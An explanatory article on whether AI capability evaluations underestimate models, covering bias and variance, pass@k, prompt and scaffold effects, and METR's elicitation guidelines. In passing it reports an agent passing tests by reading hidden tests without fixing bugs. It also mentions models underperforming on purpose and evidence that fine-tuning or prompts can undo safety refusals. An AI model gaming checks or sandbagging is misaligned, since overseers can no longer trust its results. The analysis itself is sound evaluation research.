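# Do AI Capability Evaluations Underestimate Models? Bias, Variance and the Number of Elicitation Attempts

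## Capability scores as statistical estimates

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, most often the percentage of tasks the model completed. Developers and regulators use these scores when deciding whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it could take over particular jobs. Most of the models are large language models, which read and write text in small chunks called tokens. Many now work as agents that run commands, look at the results and choose the next step.

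A capability score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list conditions an evaluator has to fix, including the access method, the model's settings, the extra tools and the token limit. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model on the same tasks and publish different scores without either making a mistake.

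### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to measure how well a new model fixes software bugs. The team collects 100 bugs from real projects, each with automated tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. It writes a prompt, which explains the task and how to submit an answer. A language model only produces text, so the team also builds a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output to the model, and shortens the history when it grows too long. The team gives the model a command line and a code editor as tools. Finally, it sets a token budget of one million, so each run stops once the model has read and written that much text, even if the task is unfinished.

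These choices make up one configuration. A run is one execution of that configuration on one task. The team first tries a few tasks to catch broken software, then launches 100 runs, one per bug. Fifty runs end with passing tests, so the team publishes a score of 50%.

The 50 failures have different causes. Some of the bugs may be beyond the model. In other runs, the model may have misread the prompt, or the scaffold may have cut off an error message the model needed. A run can also fail only because the budget ran out, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. And since models usually choose their words partly at random, a few of the failures would have been successes on another attempt.

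### Elicitation and its price

Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to bring out a trained model's performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that without this work, evaluators may badly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get out of the same model. Evaluators can also overestimate a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of public bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of overfitting, where an evaluator tunes the setup so closely to particular tasks that the gain does not carry over to others.

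In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used published experiments to work out how much computing power the main techniques need. Some require extra training once, and others use more computing power on every run. The table lists them roughly in the order in which an evaluator would be billed for them today.

| Technique | What it involves | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of a run, as a multiple of a plain run |
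|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or showing solved examples | None | About 10 for step-by-step reasoning, 5 to 50 for solved examples |
| Tools | Access to a web browser, calculator or search engine | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 1 |
| Scaffolds | Splitting a task among copies of the model, with memory and a search over partial solutions | None | About 80 to 100 |
| Choosing among candidates | Generating 100 answers and submitting the one that a trained checker rates highest | About 0.05% | About 200 |
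| Fine-tuning | Further training on selected examples | About 0.04% to 10% | About 1 |

Tools are near the top because their training cost dates from 2023. Current models can mostly use tools already, and McFadyen and colleagues simply gave theirs a command line and a programming language where the tasks required them. Fine-tuning is at the bottom because its cost comes before the first run. If a plain run costs $1, a scaffold that multiplies the cost by 80 would bring the total for 100 tasks to $8,000. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of the roughly $50 million that Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4's training would cost $50,000.

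Neither sum includes labour, which can be the larger obstacle. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of the models in one study and put less effort into the rest.

### Three meanings of "more attempts"

Suppose the team distrusts its 50% and decides to make more attempts. It could do any of three things.

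An evaluator could make repeated runs, executing the same configuration again on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of a dozen configurations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and scores still varied at the setting that in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words. Repeating runs gives a more precise estimate of the chance of success on each task without changing that chance.

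An evaluator could try new configurations, which change the chance of success itself and can lower it. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 points counting those runs as failures. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffolds alone.

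The team could also allow larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues let each run in their main experiment use 5 million to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance for the benchmarks they used. Strictly, changing the budget creates a new configuration, but it is useful to name the budget separately because an evaluator can increase it gradually while holding everything else fixed and measure how performance changes. Larger budgets usually improve performance, although some experiments have found that longer runs do worse.

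Repeated runs are most easily confused with resubmissions within a single run. The models in that experiment could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in one condition they were told after each answer whether it was correct. These resubmissions are not repeated runs, because the model carries information from one answer to the next and all the answers draw on the same budget, whereas a repeated run starts over with nothing carried over from earlier runs.

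Everything that follows depends on keeping the three apart. Ten repeated runs of a bad scaffold yield a precise measurement of a bad scaffold.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimate is the number someone calculates, and the estimand is the exact quantity they want to know. The team's estimate is 50%. If the team wants to know the best the model could do, its estimand is the success rate under the best configuration within stated limits on method and money. Those limits are harder to state than they seem, but suppose for now that the estimand is 60%.

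If the team repeated its whole evaluation many times, bias would be the average difference between the estimate and the estimand. Variance would be the average squared distance between the estimate and its own average, so it measures scatter but not whether the estimates are centred on the estimand. Mean squared error would be the average squared distance between the estimate and the estimand, so it reflects both bias and variance.

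The relation between them takes a few lines. Write T for the estimand, X for the estimate in one repetition, and m for the average of X over all repetitions. Then

X − T = (X − m) + (m − T)

and squaring both sides gives

(X − T)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − T) + (m − T)².

Now average over the repetitions. The first term on the right becomes the variance. In the middle term, m − T is a fixed number and X − m averages to zero, so the term vanishes. The last term is the bias squared. Hence

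mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true score is 60%, and the team's evaluation gives 45% half the time and 55% the other half. The errors are −15 and −5 points, their squares are 225 and 25, and the mean squared error is 125. The average estimate is 50%, so the bias is −10 points and its square is 100. Each estimate is 5 points from that average, so the variance is 25.

Most of the error here is bias, so a better scaffold could help more than repeated runs. If all the scatter comes from luck in the runs, running every task four times and averaging would cut the variance to about 6, but the total error would only fall from 125 to 106. A scaffold that lifted the average to 57% would reduce the squared bias to 9. The variance could then be as high as 97, a typical scatter of nearly 10 points, and the total error would still be slightly lower than with averaging.

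Bias is harder to detect than variance. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) evaluates estimates of how much of a program can ever be reached by fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it masses of generated inputs. The paper also measures bias and variance over repeated trials, and it can calculate bias because its artificial test programs have a known maximum. Evaluators of language models rarely know the true maximum. They can estimate variance by repeating runs, but repetition doesn't reveal that scores are consistently too low.

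### The noise in a score of 50%

The typical scatter of an estimate, the square root of its variance, goes by the name of standard error. For a success rate p from n independent runs, one on each task, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the team's score is compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to about 60%. Halving the interval's width would take 400 tasks.

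The interval relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. At the extreme, a model that fails all 100 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. The theorem also assumes that tasks are independent, but if ten of the bugs come from the same project, the model may fix or miss them together. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

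The 5-point standard error combines two sources of chance: which tasks the team collected and how the runs went. Suppose two models both score 50%, but one has an even chance of fixing each bug, while the other always fixes the same half and never fixes the rest. The formula gives both a standard error of 5 points, but if the same 100 tasks were rerun, only the first model's score would vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the two sources in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and point out that repeated runs can reduce only the variation that comes from the runs. The 5-point figure is therefore right for a claim about bugs of this kind in general. It is usually too large for a claim about these 100 bugs, as the US standards agency NIST explains in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

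Real agents fall between the two imaginary models. One configuration in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 34.4% on its 500 tasks. A single pass has a standard error of 2.1 points by the formula, but the scores from the ten passes over the same tasks had a spread of 1.5 points.

### Success in at least one of k runs

Repeated runs can also serve a different purpose. Instead of averaging them, an evaluator can ask whether any of them succeeded. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

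pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent run, its pass@5 is 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. The score is higher because pass@5 requires only one success in five runs, not because the model or the configuration has improved.

The formula holds for one task at a time, and applying it to an average score can greatly overestimate pass@k. For the configuration above, the average of 34.4% gives a predicted pass@5 of 88%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so many of the extra runs go to bugs that the agent would have fixed anyway or almost never fixes. In the extreme case of the model that always fixes half of the bugs and never fixes the others, pass@k is 50% for every k.

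There is a subtler trap in estimating it, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, identified when they tested Codex, an early code-writing model. It is tempting to put the observed success rate on a task into the formula, but the result is biased. Take a task with p = 0.5, where the true pass@2 is 75%, and run it twice. The observed rate is 0, 50% or 100% with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the formula turns those into 0, 75% and 100%. The average is 62.5%, well short of 75%. Chen and colleagues instead make n runs, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and calculate

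1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success, and on average it comes out right.

A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if there is a way to recognise the successful run. A version of Codex with further training produced a correct program within 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only one program per problem, choosing the one with the highest average probability per token under the model, 44.5% of the problems were solved. Whether 77.5% fairly describes what the model could do depends on whether its user has tests to run on the programs.

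### Two questions about the usual score

Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most research on agents still reports one run per task, and many evaluations also use only one modest budget. Does a score obtained this way underestimate, on average, the best the model could do?

The natural way to correct an underestimate is to use more runs, better scaffolds and bigger budgets. But each new configuration adds its own noise, and an evaluator who reports the highest of several noisy scores will tend to report one that is too high. The other question is therefore whether these changes also make the score less stable and, if so, which of the three is responsible.

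## What "maximum capability" means

The bug-fixing team's score was 10 points too low only because the example assumed that the best the model could do was 60%. In a real evaluation, the bias of a score has no definite value until somebody decides what "the best" covers.

Let c stand for a configuration and s(c) for its expected score, the average it would reach over endless runs on endless tasks of the same kind. Let C be the class of configurations that count, and R the limit on what anyone may spend. The maximum capability is then

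T(C, R) = the highest s(c) among configurations in C that cost no more than R.

Suppose the team's own configuration costs $2 a run and averages 50%, while a better scaffold at the same price averages 60%. With a larger token budget, that scaffold costs $20 a run and averages 70%. Fine-tuning the model on solved bugs costs another $50,000 and raises the average to 78%. If C contains only prompts and scaffolds and R is $2 a run, T is 60% and the bias is −10 points. If R rises to $20 a run, T is 70% and the bias is −20 points. If C also includes fine-tuning and R covers its cost, T is 78% and the bias is −28 points. The starting model and the published score are the same in all three cases.

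Widening C or raising R can never lower T, because every configuration that was available before is still available. Anyone arguing that a score is an underestimate can therefore strengthen the argument just by choosing a wider C or a higher R.

### Five candidate estimands

"What a model can do" may refer to any of at least five quantities. The table gives invented values for the same bug-fixing model, which costs $2 a run.

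| Estimand | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance at default settings | What will an ordinary user get? | 50% |
| Mean score of the best configuration | What could a skilled team expect from one run per task? | 60% |
| pass@k, with k = 10 | How often would at least one of ten runs succeed? | 75% |
| Best that a specified user could reach | What could a small company do with a public scaffold? | 55% |
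| Best that any method could reach | Does any prompt or modification lead to success? | 100% |

A company that will use the model without changes needs to know its average score under the default setup. This average is a poor guide to what a determined user could get, and a developer can quickly lower it by changing the default instructions. It also depends on how users phrase their requests. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than twenty models on several equivalent wordings of questions from six benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the median model answered 55% of the questions correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figure was 37%.

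The mean score of the best configuration is T(C, R) itself. It suits a team that will tune its setup before deploying the model, and it is arguably the fair basis for comparing models. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that giving every model the same prompt can handicap some of them, so an evaluator should look for the conditions that suit each one. The drawback is that nobody can try every configuration in a large class.

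Maximum capability also depends on whether the evaluator chooses the configuration with the best average score or chooses the best one for each task and then averages. Suppose one scaffold fixes every web bug and no database bugs, another does the reverse, and the tasks are split evenly between the two types. The best single scaffold scores 50%, but choosing the better scaffold for each bug gives 100%. If software can make that choice from the bug report alone, the combination is itself a legitimate configuration. If the evaluator chooses after seeing which scaffold worked, nobody without the answers could achieve the 100%.

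Pass@k is the natural measure for a user who can retry and recognise a success. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, even call pass@k "capability" and the average success rate "accuracy". They trained two small models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The smaller model's accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but its pass@k at large k did not improve, so whether training made it more capable depends on which measure is used. Of the problems it had solved one to four times in 256 runs before training, 16.7% went unsolved in all 256 runs afterwards.

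A model can score higher on pass@k while becoming less dependable. Let A be the chance of success on one try at a question. For two independent tries, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − A)², and the chance that both succeed is A². These add up to 2A, so if two models have the same average A across questions, the one with the higher pass@2 is less likely to succeed on both tries, by the same amount. Faghih and colleagues found the same trade-off with five wordings of each question. They compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, the model that more often succeeded on at least one wording less often succeeded on all five.

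Varying a prompt's wording between tries can raise the chance of success above pass@k for a single prompt. When Faghih and colleagues tried five wordings once each instead of one wording five times, the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

For dangerous capabilities, regulators mostly care about what a particular kind of person could do with the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. This ties C and R to conditions outside the laboratory. But the evaluator has to guess how skilled and rich the attacker is, and what the attacker could do can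 change even if the model doesn't, for instance when somebody publishes a better scaffold.

Defining maximum capability as the best score that any method could reach avoids that guesswork, but makes it nearly useless as a measurement. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple code, which the network carries out step by step. Qiu and colleagues built this network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the proof does not show that any trained model works this way. It does show the problem with allowing any prompt, because the network's maximum score would be 100% on every task with a computable answer, even though whoever wrote the prompt had supplied the skill.

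### Ability and "trying"

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows up on one occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails out of anxiety. They complain that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without the ability being tested, but rarely consider that it can fail despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a failure on a test of whether a model understands that people can hold false beliefs. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign higher probability to the right answer.

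Harding and Sharadin start from a definition they think most machine-learning researchers implicitly hold, which is that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions. This is close to taking the mean score of the best configuration and requiring it to reach a pass mark. They object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing the addition.

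Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. A model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being aimed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. To test for it, an evaluator changes the input in some ways that should affect the answer and others that should not. In an addition problem, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and measures reliability on the rest.

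The condition handles coincidences well, but the score then depends on how many outputs the evaluator discards. Suppose a model tries to do 60 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 54 of them. Its ordinary score is 54%, and its success rate when it tries is 90%. If the other 40 tasks were harder, 90% overestimates its success rate on the whole set. Harding and Sharadin accept that an evaluator should be wary when a model tries to do only a narrow range of tasks, and that for some tasks almost any rewording changes what the model has to do.

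### Hard cases

A prompt that contains the answer makes the "any method" estimand useless. It can also make the best-configuration estimand useless if C includes every possible prompt and the evaluator scores only the original tasks, since one long prompt could list the fixes for all 100 bugs. Defining s(c) over an endless supply of tasks of the same kind prevents this, because the list would not help with the 101st bug. In practice, this means the evaluator scores the final configuration on held-out tasks, which were not used to choose it. General advice, such as a reminder to run the tests before submitting, can stay in the prompt because it also applies to new bugs.

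Fine-tuning is harder, because it can reveal a skill the model already had or teach it a new one, and the starting score may be identical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model absorbs. Before the model learns from training example i, record its surprise at the correct answer, ℓᵢ, in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that answer). Let L be its average surprise on fresh examples after training. The excess description length is

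EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose L is 0.1 bits and two models both start at 1 bit per answer. One drops to 0.1 after 10 examples, for a total of 9 bits, and the other needs 1,000 examples, for a total of 900. The first pattern is what one would expect if the skill was already there and the model only had to learn when to use it. But Donoway and colleagues worked with theory and toy models, and their measure gives an amount of information without a natural line between revealing and teaching.

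Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two by experiment. They trained a small model on a stronger model's solutions, using only questions that the small model could already answer some of the time. Accuracy rose, but pass@k did not meaningfully. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released another version of the small model, reportedly trained on 800,000 of the stronger model's responses. That version improved on both measures, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in the responses. But the two versions also differed greatly in how much training they received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge.

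Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, though they accept that fine-tuning that takes very few resources gives indirect evidence about the original. This distinction hardly matters for the specified-user estimand. If the attacker has the weights, the money and suitable training examples, the fine-tuned score is the relevant one, whether the training revealed the skill or taught it.

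Language models usually give every possible output some probability, so almost nothing is impossible with unlimited runs, and one success in a million may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks each token uniformly at random. It could produce any proof or program by luck, but they conclude that hardly any claim about its abilities is true. Kim and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a minimum chance of success, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also sets a minimum, to keep lucky guesses from counting as capability.

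Nothing about the model itself justifies choosing one of these thresholds, but a particular user's situation can. Suppose a thief would gain $1 million from a working attack, pays $2 a run, and can check automatically whether a run succeeded. It is worth continuing to try if the chance of success per run is above two in a million. If every failed run might alert the victim, the thief would need a much higher chance. Pass@k rises with the number of retries. For a task with a one-in-a-million chance of success per run, pass@256 is about 0.03% and pass@1,000,000 is about 63%. But it does not include the price of the runs or the risk of alerting the victim.

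When a model refuses a task, the default average rightly counts the refusal as a failure, since an ordinary user gets nothing, but this doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training usually makes models try harmful tasks less often without changing their success rate when they do try. They cite evidence that modest fine-tuning can undo the training and that some prompts get around it. Similarly, they argue that a system with a perfect content filter cannot produce the harmful output, but the model inside it still can. They are less sure about a model that no prompt could induce to try, where it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. When capability is measured for a specified attacker, a refusal counts as a failure only if that attacker can't get past it. Deliberate underperformance poses a similar problem, but it is harder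 to notice than a refusal.

The last case involves a second person. Suppose an agent could complete an online fraud except that a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. If the estimand is what the agent could do unaided, this counts as a failure. If the estimand is what a criminal could do with the agent, the CAPTCHA doesn't prevent the fraud, because the criminal can solve it in a few seconds and let the agent continue. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. The evaluator can include a human helper in C, but has to specify what the helper may do, because if the helper also planned the fraud, the result would measure the helper's ability instead of the agent's.

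### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR, formerly called ARC Evals, made an early attempt to turn these judgements into a procedure. Its guidelines aim to measure the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". METR gives three reasons for not simply testing the model as it is: thieves or employees might modify it, many users might discover better prompts, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

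The evaluator begins with basic fine-tuning, good tools and the best available scaffold, then improves the setup on development tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on separate test tasks and sorts the remaining failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.

A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and a website that blocks the agent because it looks like a bot, as with the CAPTCHA. The evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, continue the run from that point, or count the run as a success.

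Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a technical concept or lacks a hint that only one task requires. The evaluator should try to reduce them on the development tasks but must leave them uncorrected on the test tasks. Real and spurious failures can be hard to tell apart. If an agent always underestimates how many tokens a plan will use, the failure is spurious because one sentence in the prompt could correct it, but if its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the failure is real.

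A trade-off is a failure with an easy fix that could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can treat such failures as spurious, or work on them during development and accept those that remain.

This procedure gives sensible answers in several of the hard cases, and it takes much less work than searching for the best configuration. Its main weakness is that it lets evaluators count a spurious failure as a success. If an agent refuses at the third of ten steps, we don't know whether it could have completed the last seven. The resulting score predicts how an improved configuration would perform, but that configuration may not exist, and the score can be too high.

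The word "plausible" also leaves C partly undefined. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and suggests testing the declaration later by having another team try. It concedes that a team with 100 different strategies might find a large gain within a week, and does not ask evaluators to rule this out. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

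### Capability relative to a protocol

Some researchers would object to looking for a maximum at all. Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *CreditAudit*, argue that capability is "not a protocol-free constant", where a protocol means the instructions, format rules and other conditions around a question. They propose averaging twice, over the tasks and over a range of reasonable protocols:

capability = average over tasks and protocols of the chance of a correct answer.

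An ordinary benchmark score measures performance under just one protocol. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions.

In practice, this objection matters more for agents than for multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues ran models on three multiple-choice tests with several harmless variants of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Scores typically moved by 0.63 to 2.63 points, depending on the model. In Starace's experiment, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 14 to 28 points.

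Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading any score as a measure of capability already assumes a theory of what capability is. The usual theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, treats a score as a true value plus random error. Item response theory instead estimates a hidden ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, giving more weight to questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Under this theory, two models that both score 50% can have different abilities.

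The choice of theory can reverse the sign of the bias. When Jo and Wilson adapt these theories to language models, they assume that the effects of phrasing average out to zero, so the true value is an average over natural phrasings. Suppose reasonable configurations average 50% and the best one reaches 60%. An evaluation that averages 55% underestimates the maximum and overestimates the average, each by 5 points.

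The maximum is still meaningful. Once an evaluator has stated the tasks, the scoring rule, C and R, T(C, R) is a definite number, even if it is difficult to find, just as water has a definite boiling point once the air pressure is stated. The average that Song and colleagues prefer also requires the evaluator to state which protocols are reasonable and how much weight each should get. Carro and colleagues add that the evaluator should identify the system, including its version and whether it has been fine-tuned.

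There is no single ranking of models by capability, because the order can change with the compute budget. One model might reach 60% at $2 a run and 62% at $20, while another reaches 50% and 70%. This is a reason to report a capability curve, which plots performance against compute, instead of one number.

If C means "all known scaffolds", T also depends on the date, because it can rise whenever someone invents a new one. A fixed list allows a fair check of the original estimate, but an attacker next year will not be limited to it. For a dangerous capability, it makes sense to choose the attacker first and derive C and R from what that attacker could plausibly obtain while the model is in use. The scoring rule also depends on the attacker's situation. Pass@k is suitable if failed attempts have little consequence and successes are easy to recognise, and the mean score of the best configuration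 is suitable if there is only one chance.

The bug-fixing team could state its target as the expected success rate on new bugs of the same kind, with one submission per bug, any prompt or scaffold that was public on 1 December 2026, no fine-tuning, and at most $20 a run. With the invented figures above, that target is 70%. A real team would not know the number, but the bias in its 50% result would be clearly defined, so it could try to estimate it.

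## The argument that scores are biased low

METR, as Starace notes, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds, since better elicitation can make a very large difference to performance. The argument that scores are generally too low has three premises:

1. No configuration's true average exceeds the maximum over its class.
2. Evaluators try only part of the class.
3. Nothing else raises the reported score by as much as the incomplete search lowers it.

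If all three hold, reported scores are too low on average.

It helps to write this as an equation. Let c now be the configuration that an evaluator ended up using, and let s(c) count only genuine successes on the kind of task that the score is supposed to describe. The elicitation gap is g = T − s(c). Let u be the average amount by which the reported score exceeds s(c), for whatever reason. Then

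bias = u − g.

With the bug-fixing team's target of 70% and true average of 50%, g is 20 points. But suppose the agent passes another 12% of the tasks by finding the hidden tests and writing code that satisfies them without fixing the bug. The expected score is then 62%, and the bias is −8 points. If the agent passes 25% of the tasks that way instead, the expected score is 75%, which is 5 points too high.

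### What the first two premises establish

By definition, no configuration beats the maximum, so no experiment could refute this. But the limit applies to true averages, not reported scores, which can exceed T if the runs happen to go well or the grader makes mistakes.

The argument also applies only if the tested configuration belongs to the class. Suppose a laboratory tests the bug-fixing model at $20 a run and correctly reports 70%. A small company that can spend only $2 a run will get at most 60% from any prompt or scaffold. The laboratory's score is 10 points too high as an estimate of what the company could get from the model.

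The premise that evaluators try only part of the class is empirical and obviously true. It doesn't prove by itself that there is a gap, since a team that tries three scaffolds out of hundreds may happen to include the best one. But g is never negative, so the average gap across many evaluations is above zero as long as some teams miss the best configuration, and the important question is how large that average is.

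### Gains from better prompts

Leaderboards typically give every model the same fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects scores on HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The study ran six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical, and compared HELM's usual prompt with four alternatives. One changed only the format, and another asked the model to reason step by step. The other two came from automatic optimisers, which used questions outside the test set to search for helpful solved examples and, in one case, better instructions.

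| Model | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

The best prompt raised scores by about 6 points on average, and nearly all of that gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning. The optimisers added about 0.1 points on average. The gain was smallest for o3 Mini, the only one of the six models that already reasons before it answers, and its best score came from the change of format.

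Some effects are much larger than the average. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model has to calculate a medical value from a patient's notes, optimising the prompt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 35.3%, but o3 Mini's only from 34.0% to 34.7%. With the standard prompt, Claude looked 13 points worse than a model it could match. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one optimiser's prompt instead lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

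*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that optimising the prompts changed which models ranked highest, but it tested no reasoning models and ran each optimisation only once. So most of the evidence that better prompts raise scores comes from models that don't reason unless prompted to, unlike most leading models today.

### Gains from better scaffolds

Changing an agent's scaffold can change its measured score by anywhere from a few percentage points to almost 50. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, collects some of the largest differences. On one public leaderboard, replacing SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, with a general-purpose scaffold cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. For o4-mini, the difference was nearly 48 points.

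These figures can easily mislead because they give the difference between the best and worst scaffolds tried, while g is the difference between the scaffold an evaluator uses and the best one available. For example, g is not 34 points for an evaluator who would never have used a general-purpose scaffold for programming tasks.

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds each. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, so the scaffold's 0.3% share corresponds to a typical effect of up to √(0.003 × 0.25), or nearly 3 percentage points. One of the models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

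The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking tasks in three scaffolds. Similarly, the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time, and no scaffold was consistently best for both models. If R is a tight limit on spending, a cheaper scaffold can still matter, since the same money buys longer runs.

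METR has tested a common complaint about its work, that it uses plain scaffolds when companies have put great effort into products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its time horizon in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It also compared GPT-5's time horizon in Codex with its time horizon in Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

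Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed.

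I would not read this as proof that g is close to zero.

 

Both products normally work alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help even though no user was present. METR also thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve its versions of the products. The baseline was METR's own scaffolds. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR now chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of development tasks and fixes spurious failures before starting the real test. The comparison suggests that an evaluator who takes this much care loses little by not using a commercial product, but it is weaker evidence about evaluators who use the first scaffold that runs.

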